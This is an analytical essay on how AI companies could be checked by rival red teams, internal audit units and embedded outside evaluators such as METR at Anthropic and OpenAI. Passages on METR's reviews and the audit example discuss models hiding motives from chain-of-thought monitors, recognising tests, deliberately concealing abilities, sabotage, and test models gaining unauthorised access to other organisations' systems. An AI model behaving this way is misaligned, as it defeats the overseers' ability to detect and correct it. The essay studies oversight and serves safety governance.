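As the teams become more alike, they miss more flaws, but the estimate of missed flaws falls. A board should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum, provided both teams have searched for the same kinds of flaw. If they divide the work, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. The four outside evaluators OpenAI named in November 2026 have different tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so this method would be of little use for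 estimating what they had missed.

### Who judges, and what earns a reward

The board has to decide which team did better, because managers who want to release a model have a reason to prefer the team that raised fewer objections. A voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 would make this easier. It provides for an independent board committee that receives both internal and external reports (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). But few directors could tell which of two conflicting reports was right, so the committee would probably need a technical referee from neither team.

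Rewards should depend on findings that the referee has confirmed, because a team that earns a bonus for every failed answer would also profit from grading mistakes. In one of OpenAI's tests of Claude, which used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), Claude scored slightly worse than OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. One prompt asked how a landlord could turn away families, old people and disabled people while appearing to obey the law. Claude Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria, such as credit history, to apply equally to every applicant, and the grader wrongly counted this as a failure.

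Indianapolis set a sensible precedent by paying its workers out of savings they had already made. But a bonus for each confirmed flaw would still encourage testers to look for flaws that are easy to find, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts. The board could reduce this by paying more for severe flaws and keeping most of the testers' pay fixed. It could also plant hard-to-find flaws to check that both teams were still looking for them.

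The rivals also need different methods. Two teams that run the same benchmark and use the same model to grade the answers tend to make the same mistakes. Bowman and colleagues wrote that no single research team can explore every useful kind of test. The board can keep the results comparable by telling both teams which dangers to look for, while letting each choose its own methods.

### Cost, secrecy and antitrust law

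A second team costs money and, perhaps more importantly, takes skilled people away from other work. Whether it is worth having depends on the alternative. If the same money would raise the first team's catch rate from 60 to 75 per cent, enlarging that team would be better than paying for a rival whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with its own. If the rival's misses were independent, the rival would be the better choice. A company could limit the cost by using rival teams only for its most capable models, or for a few models chosen at random. Bowman and colleagues suggest that openly releasing test materials would be easier to scale than coordinating with another developer.

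Competition also gives teams a reason to hoard their findings. A team might keep a flaw secret until the end of a contest so that its rival can't build on it, or save it for the next contest, and meanwhile nobody fixes it. One remedy is to have each team send every finding to the referee immediately and to give credit by time of arrival. The referee would keep minor flaws from the other team until the contest ended, but would tell the engineers about serious ones at once.

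A team may also try to win by being lenient. This is likely if managers can choose which report to act on or which team to rehire, and the same danger arises when a company chooses among licensed auditors. The board can remove much of the temptation by requiring an answer to every confirmed objection, whichever team raised it, but this leads to more false alarms. If two teams each wrongly object to 10 per cent of safe models, and their errors are independent, 19 per cent of safe models will draw an objection from at least one team.

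Competition between companies raises further problems, most obviously secrecy. As Ehsan points out, a company that lets a rival probe its model reveals what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. The rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is known as distillation. The terms OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 would have reduced these risks, since neither company could have kept the other's data or tested the other's unreleased models. But they would also have excluded research models like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Even in 2025, Anthropic could not use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning.

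Legal liability is another deterrent. Musk said that a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. A written warning would help anyone trying to hold the company accountable, because it proves what the company knew. Ehsan argues that companies that volunteer for such tests take on a legal risk that others avoid by refusing, so the arrangement is unlikely to last unless it is compulsory.

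Rivals might also go easy on each other. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies could certify each other's models in a way that keeps out newcomers without making anyone much safer. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, similarly suspects that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could let them write the rules for everyone else. Including smaller companies among the testers, and publishing the results as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, would make it harder for the leading companies to go easy on each other.

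Antitrust law is the remaining obstacle. Lawyers have warned that US authorities could treat coordination among the large AI companies as an illegal restriction of output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government to consider an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, thinks none is needed. Exchanging test results is probably easier to defend than agreeing to slow down, as long as each company decides for itself when to release a model. Running two rival teams inside one company avoids the antitrust question and gives no secrets to a competitor, but the same executives usually control both budgets.

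## The proposal for an internal audit unit in AI companies

Most public companies have an internal audit team, which gives the board a check on the executives. Its members work for the company but report to the board on whether risk management is effective, and managers cannot interfere with what they do. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed such a team for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. He found no public sign at the time that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had one.

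### Supervising the supervisors

The proposal relies on the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide responsibility for risk inside a company. People in the first line make and sell the product, and manage the risks that come with it. The second line gives them expert help, and also monitors and challenges them. Internal audit, the third line, examines both and reports to the board.

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that writes software. The engineers who trained it are responsible for managing the risk that criminals will use it to break into computer networks. The safety function decides which tests and safeguards the agent needs, and checks the results. Internal auditors, who don't decide whether to release the agent, then examine whether the engineers installed the safeguards and whether the safety function's tests were good enough to rely on.

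An internal audit unit would audit the safety function, which itself checks other people's work. In Schuett's description, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. Directors need the extra opinion because many of them work part-time and depend on managers for information.

The three lines model is harder to apply when a safety team both builds and evaluates safeguards. A team that trains a classifier to block questions about weapons, and then measures how many it blocks, is assessing its own work. Job titles don't settle which line someone belongs to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell from Anthropic's policy whether its Responsible Scaling Officer makes risk decisions or advises on and challenges them. The sample organisation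 chart in Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) includes some teams that could belong to either of the first two lines.

Auditors can avoid this problem by sorting people by task instead of by team. Whoever built the classifier cannot test it, so someone else in the safety function has to. If the auditors test it themselves because nobody else can, they can no longer give the board an independent opinion on how good the testing was.

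### Schuett's argument and its limits

Schuett's main argument is that the board's information may be biased. A head of research whose career would benefit from a launch has a reason to play down the risks, and internal auditors don't. They could also find weaknesses in risk management before anyone gets hurt. An engineer whose boss threatens dismissal for raising a concern could tell the auditors in confidence, without leaking anything outside the company, though internal auditors don't usually take such reports.

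He also argues that an audit unit would make a company look responsible and might help its executives show in court that they had taken proper care. The company could get these benefits even if the audits were poor.

Schuett proposes starting the unit with a head of audit and two full-time staff, then adding up to three more over two years. He suggests that auditors could redo a risk calculation themselves, or ask an engineer to break a rule and see whether anyone notices. The second method resembles testing a team with planted faults.

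He concedes that an audit could delay a release by weeks or months, and that engineers may find the auditors annoying. The unit's success also depends heavily on who staffs it, and he doubts that any candidate has every quality the job needs. A company could retrain auditors from other industries, who may not grasp how high the stakes are, or teach auditing to specialists in AI governance, who may not learn it fast enough. He suggests doing some of both.

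The evidence for his proposal is also thin. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger internal controls and less fraud, but not to the benefits he expects in AI. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did, but this does not show that the risk fell. Schuett cites a survey he co-authored in which 86 per cent of 51 experts agreed that AGI companies should have an internal audit team, but it measured opinion rather than results.

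### What to audit, and with whose help

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices a company would face and distinguishes three levels of audit.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they could miss by looking only here | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests of dangerous abilities; classifiers | Theft of the model | Fast |
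| System | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | How dangerous the model is | More slowly |
| Governance | Who decides, and whether concerns reach them | Whether technical controls work | Slowest |

Gomez and colleagues warn companies against relying on governance audits alone, which may be tempting because they are the cheapest and least disruptive kind. They cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it had not patched known flaws in its software. The accident at OpenAI supports their warning. A governance audit in the spring of 2026 would have found an advisory group and a board committee in place, but a system audit could have found that nobody was running the monitors on tests such as ExploitGym.

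Gomez and colleagues favour staffing the unit with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Employees know how the company works and can see secret material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their employer. A fully outsourced unit looks more independent, but it would need access to far more secrets, and the firm that supplies it might also hope to sell the company consulting. The online bank Monzo began with outsourced audit, then mixed the two approaches, and had a largely in-house unit by 2024.

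The head of audit reports directly to the board under any of these arrangements. Internal auditors normally have a right to see everything they need, but an AI company has reason to limit access to the model, because a stolen copy could do great harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving general auditors the policies and records, and letting technical auditors examine models and test logs in a secure room with no outside network connection. If the company withholds technical evidence, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance, a weaker kind of opinion.

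Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year, but AI companies were releasing major models roughly every 110 days, so a finding could be three models out of date by the next review. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend updating the audit plan during the year and conducting rapid six-to-eight-week reviews when something unexpected happens. Software could check some controls continuously, but someone would also need to audit that software.

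All this takes more people than Schuett had in mind. In the sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, auditing one test of hacking ability takes 100 days of work. Two auditors who each work 220 days a year could complete four such audits a year, with little time left for anything else.

### Auditing a test of hacking ability

In a hypothetical example, a company's safety framework requires a hacking test with 20 tasks before each release. The model gets five attempts at each task, and if it succeeds even once, the safety function must recommend stronger safeguards. Staff report no successes in 100 attempts, and the company prepares to release the model.

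The auditors first check whether staff ran the test as the framework requires. They read the instructions, interview the testers and use the logs to confirm that the test ended before managers decided on the release. They also compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model planned for release, because a team in a hurry may have tested an earlier version. They find no problems, so an audit of procedure alone would end here with a clean report.

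It is harder to judge whether the test could have detected the danger. Suppose a model that succeeds in 3 per cent of attempts is already dangerous, because an attacker can try thousands of times. If the attempts are independent, such a model has about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of failing all 100 attempts in the test, so the test looks strong.

The auditors then read 30 random transcripts. In 12 of them, the model's software tools crashed before it could try anything. If that share holds for the whole test, the model had only 60 real attempts, and the chance of missing the danger rises to 0.97⁶⁰, or 16 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason.

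So the auditors repair the tools and rerun the test, both on the new model and on an older one that outside researchers have already shown can carry out such attacks. If the older model fails too, the test is too weak to be reassuring. In this example, the older model passes several tasks, and the new one succeeds in four attempts out of 100. That result meets the framework's condition for stronger safeguards, which the safety function had missed in good faith.

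The auditors send their report to the board and senior managers. The sample form from Gomez and colleagues lists each finding with its severity, its likely effect, a recommendation, the managers' response and a named owner. The auditors cannot stop the release, but their findings may give the directors, who can, a reason to do so.

Running the test again would not help if the model had deliberately hidden its ability, because it would probably hide it again. The auditors would need a different test, or a specialist in detecting this kind of deception.

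### What twelve companies have committed to

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined how far companies' published frameworks provide for this kind of checking. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria give equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 per cent for meeting the highest standard. Firm promises score better than phrases such as "may consider".

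Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Internal audit was among the weakest areas.

| Company | Internal audit | Risk committee of the board | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 33% |
| G42 | 25% | 10% or less | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% or less | 21% |
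| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% or less | 20% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% or less | 18% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% or less | 16% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 10% |

The other four companies, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Cohere, scored zero on internal audit and 10 per cent or less on the board committee. Microsoft received its 50 per cent for stating that its framework is subject to independent internal audit. But it is unclear from that statement whether auditors assess the dangers of its models or only check whether staff followed procedure.

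OpenAI's two scores are mismatched. Its board committee can demand reports and reverse management's decisions, but its framework provides no internal auditors to identify what the directors should ask about.

These scores rate what companies have written, which can differ from what they do. Meta scored zero, although Schuett found from its stock-market filings that it has an internal audit team, and xAI released Grok 4 without the published test results its framework had led people to expect. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a process existed on paper, not whether it was well designed. They used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which has since been replaced, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The scores are most useful for showing what an outsider could hold each company to, which is very little for internal audit.

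### The European Union's code

European regulators have gone some way towards the Three Lines Model. Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, requires companies to assign responsibility for the gravest risks at every level. It describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be good enough:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees risk management.
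- Executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates.
- A different executive, with no responsibility for research or product development, supports and monitors them.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the whole system is adequate.

The separation between the executives should help where a safety chief would otherwise also be in charge of building models. It helps less when a safety team tests its own classifier, since the rule applies only to executives. The code also requires the board to oversee whether people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Auditors would need the computing power to rerun tests.

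However, a company can comply without an internal audit unit. The arrangement above is one accepted way of meeting the commitment, and it allows "an internal audit function, or equivalent". The code lists internal auditors among the bodies that might share the work, but only "if available". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table comparing companies' policies, summarises this as a duty to designate someone to provide assurance, with support from internal audit, which is stricter than the code's wording.

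Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

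### The test case of banking

Banks have used the Three Lines Model longer than most other industries. Regulators began recommending it after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and in a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96 per cent of those at financial institutions said their employer had adopted it. Yet Schuett found no good study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk.

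The evidence is better for risk departments, the banks' counterpart to a safety function. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) rated the strength and independence of these departments at large American banking groups, using measures such as the chief risk officer's pay and standing. Groups that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to rare but very large losses. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with less exposure to such losses the next.

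This is an argument for giving an AI company's head of safety high rank and direct access to the board. It is weaker evidence for internal audit, which the index was not designed to measure. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. The researchers could count bad loans, but nobody can yet compare AI companies by how many catastrophes they cause.

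Critics of the model in banking have found weaknesses that AI companies could easily share. Schuett reports their complaints that risk staff were too close to the people making profits and often lacked the skill to challenge them. Some critics also feared that with several groups in charge of risk, each would assume another had dealt with it.

### Paperwork for auditors

In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power argued that an organisation has to make its work auditable before anyone can audit it, so it produces records for the auditors to check. He thought this could go wrong in two ways. Staff may keep the paperwork separate from the real work, which carries on as before, or they may change the real work to suit the auditors.

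Internal audits could go wrong at an AI company in two ways. The safety team might write a polished safety case that the engineers never read. Or it might replace open-ended searches for new dangers, which often find nothing and leave messy notes, with standard tests that produce tidy tables. The second outcome is worse because the audit would have made the company less safe.

Auditors of AI can often repeat the work itself, which is the best reply to this objection. A model is a computer file, so an auditor with access can run the same test on it the next day, whereas a hospital inspector cannot rerun last winter's emergency visits. In the hacking example, the paperwork was flawless, and the auditors found the problem only because they read the transcripts and ran the test themselves. Schuett's methods include replication and stress testing, so his proposal does not depend on paperwork alone.

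This reply works only if the company pays for the expertise and computing power and gives auditors access to the model. Even then, safety staff may come to prefer tests that are easy to repeat. As a precaution, the company could give auditors some assignments with no checklist. Schuett suggests telling them to find as many flaws as possible.

Auditors cannot re-run a decision to see why it was made. To find out why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June 2026, auditors would have to rely on interviews and whatever people wrote down at the time.

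## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders can usually interview a company's staff and read its internal records only if the company allows it. METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, began getting this kind of access from Anthropic in August 2025, when it reviewed the company's assessment of its own models. By October 2026, METR had six embedded evaluators at Anthropic. Embedded evaluators are employed by an outside body but work inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI promised similar access and signed narrower agreements in November.

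### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

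METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR had read the unredacted report, a review by another Anthropic team and sample data from the tests. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic let it contact volunteers privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published.

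One item on the list exposed a mistake Anthropic's staff had made about their own training process. Monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, and this works less well if training has rewarded the model for leaving such thoughts out. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic gave its first answer in bad faith.

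METR still thought some of the reasoning was weak. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might not be a complex task, since training could teach a model never to write the motive down. A model might learn to recognise tests in the same way, and its good behaviour in them would then prove little. Anthropic had also succeeded in finding planted flaws, but METR thought these were too broad and easy to trigger to show whether it could find subtler ones. METR considered the danger unlikely mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

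METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability that the tests could no longer rule the ability out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 per cent.

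Five survey participants had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the method was lopsided, because people can misread a survey question in either direction. Following up only on alarming answers corrects the mistakes that exaggerate the risk and keeps those that understate it.

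METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It expected Anthropic to correct the miscount, so it published one review of the original report and another of the expected corrected version. It also recommended a larger survey, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1 per cent.

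METR also objected in May that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers altogether. By November it estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside this estimate, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Whether they had crossed it matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to models that could automate AI research.

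In all three of these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. In May, however, the safety staff had reached a sound conclusion on evidence that did not support it. Directors who read only the verdicts would think the staff had done well each time. A team that keeps drawing conclusions its evidence does not support will eventually be wrong, and outside evidence may not be available to correct it.

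Having to hand over records can also improve a company's own work. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. In August, while assembling material for METR, it noticed some transcripts it had missed and found a fourth incident, according to the company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

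### From a veto to limited redactions

For most of this period, METR needed the companies' permission to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review, although it redacted nothing. The same terms applied to a brief October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR had agreed to before the terms improved. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI was stricter and required its communications and legal team to approve the published account.

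That summer OpenAI tried giving outside evaluators closer access. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to its offices from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring that the company says it has since fixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

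A company's veto can affect what reviewers write even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who hope to be invited back may soften their wording before anyone asks. METR states that it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks in October 2025 and October 2026. Readers cannot verify this, and they would not know if a company had blocked a review.

In September 2026 both companies promised to give up control over what evaluators publish. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the progress of AI models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, and a few days later it endorsed "editorial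 independence" for assessors. At the end of the month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which commits them to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Within days Anthropic had become more flexible, and on 15 October it announced its agreement with METR.

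### Six evaluators at Anthropic

The six METR staff working inside Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, CNA reports. Anthropic has told employees that they may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Architecture is the most debatable exclusion, since a model's design can affect how easily anyone can monitor it. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will try to share architectural details where the need is great enough.

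METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't block them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

Anthropic offers these terms only to evaluators it knows well. It told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms until it has established a working relationship with them.

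| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More internal information | Anything, subject to redactions they can dispute in public | None announced |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

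The tiers make sense because a company can't know in advance whether a new evaluator will keep its secrets. But they also mean that a new evaluator has to please the company before being free to criticise it. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing what an evaluator must do to move up a tier and letting someone else decide whether the evaluator has done it.

In *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Infobae reports four conditions that Anthropic thinks outside evaluators should meet: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. METR does well on independence because it lives on donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it acknowledges that several of these companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Independence is harder to establish for Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, because it is Accenture's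 AI business. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Having committed so much money to Anthropic's safeguards, Accenture will find it awkward to report that they don't work.

METR's November work showed that redactions can matter a lot even when the evaluator is free to complain about them. Its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced in October. METR disclosed that the public version omitted some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk, including, as Mowshowitz points out, an analysis of what might slow AI research down. Readers therefore know roughly what was removed, which is far better than not knowing, but they still can't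 check the reasoning and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord but fall well short of Altman's pledge. If that is right, the accord requires much less than the chief executives promised two weeks before they signed it.

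| Evaluator | What it assesses | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (four months) | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; researchers who can explain them | Two reports, with confidential details redacted at OpenAI's request |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | By OpenAI's usual practice, a report with confidential details redacted; METR can disclose major redactions |
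| Transluce (six weeks at first) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents; researchers who can explain them | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | How to monitor and debug training runs | The internal workings of models | Lessons learned, as the work goes on |

Apollo will test OpenAI's claim that its training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, using records that outsiders could not otherwise see. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

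But none of the four is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The company's worst failures in June and July 2026 were decisions about whether to stop a test and who needed to know about the message board. An evaluator who could read internal messages might have come across the warning and asked why the test was still running. Under the November agreements, the evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff hold much of their daily discussion, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". The closest thing to a check on decisions would be a second assessment, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out over about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include how test results inform releases.

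Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that colleagues skipped a test to meet a deadline. If no document proves it and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the researcher said. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. It also gives OpenAI a say over whether employees' accounts are published, and those accounts matter most when staff left no record of their reasons.

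OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Three safety researchers it had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. Four short assessments could still be a reasonable way to begin, since both sides will learn what goes wrong. In 2027 OpenAI has to decide whether to renew the agreements and on what terms, which should show whether it means to go further.

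### How much assurance each arrangement gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposed four levels for how much an outside check can establish. At level 1, auditors spend a limited time on a particular system with limited access, much as companies' outside testers already do. At levels 2 and 3, auditors get deeper access and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive them, so governments could rely on the result for an international treaty. The paper recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

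On this scale, METR's early reviews of Anthropic's reports were somewhat above level 1, since METR read unredacted documents and questioned the company about them. The October arrangement probably reaches level 2, because the evaluators can look at practices across the company and follow up on a remark in a meeting without negotiating for another document. OpenAI's agreements are closer to level 1, because each covers a fixed subject and the company agrees in advance to what the evaluator will see, though Apollo's access to training records is unusually deep for that level.

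Neither company is near level 4. Even at Anthropic, evaluators depend on their host for complete records, and a company can leave things out without meaning to, as Anthropic did with the transcripts it overlooked in July. For either company to move up, evaluators would need ways to test what they are told, such as drawing their own samples from the original logs or interviewing randomly chosen staff. In 2025, METR tried to compare the company's answers with those of individual employees, which was a step in this direction, although one interview can't establish much.

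The number of evaluators is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. If each evaluator works 220 days a year, the team has 1,320 working days. Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days for auditing one test of hacking ability, so the team would have time for 13 such audits a year.

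Reading transcripts is harder still. If each evaluator did nothing else and read 200 a day, the team would read 264,000 in a year, or about one in 1,800 of the 481 million that Anthropic searched. A random sample of that size would easily reveal a fault that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts. But if each of the four known incidents had left a single transcript, the sample would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of including any of them. Evaluators looking for rare events therefore need software to search for them. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged, and evaluators who use a model this way will have to check that it doesn't overlook misbehaviour by similar models.

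More evaluators would help, but they are hard to find. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. For now, six people can probably do the most good by examining a few important claims thoroughly and stating clearly which ones they did not examine.

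### Why the companies limit access

Both companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. The risk is real because METR works with several competing developers and training methods are valuable. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key to publicly available models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's six-person team at Anthropic now works behind an information barrier, so even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team has learned.

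Some secrets could also help people misuse a model if they were published. For example, a company has good reason to keep a detailed account of how to evade a monitor out of a public report until it has fixed the fault.

Commercial secrets and evidence of danger are often the same information. Competitors would value knowing how much computing power went into a model and how the company trained it, but evaluators need the same details to judge what the model might be able to do. In its 2025 review, METR thought Anthropic's redactions struck a reasonable balance, and it persuaded the company to add a summary where a redaction affected the argument. This works when the evaluator has read the redacted text, but if the company withholds it from the evaluator too, nobody outside can tell whether the company is protecting a commercial secret or avoiding embarrassment.

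The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch could do real damage, because an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager while a colleague is listening. METR had asked for private interviews with staff in its own proposal, published the day before Anthropic's announcement. The bar on working at two companies would protect secrets, and its drawback, a worse shortage of evaluators, would be tolerable.

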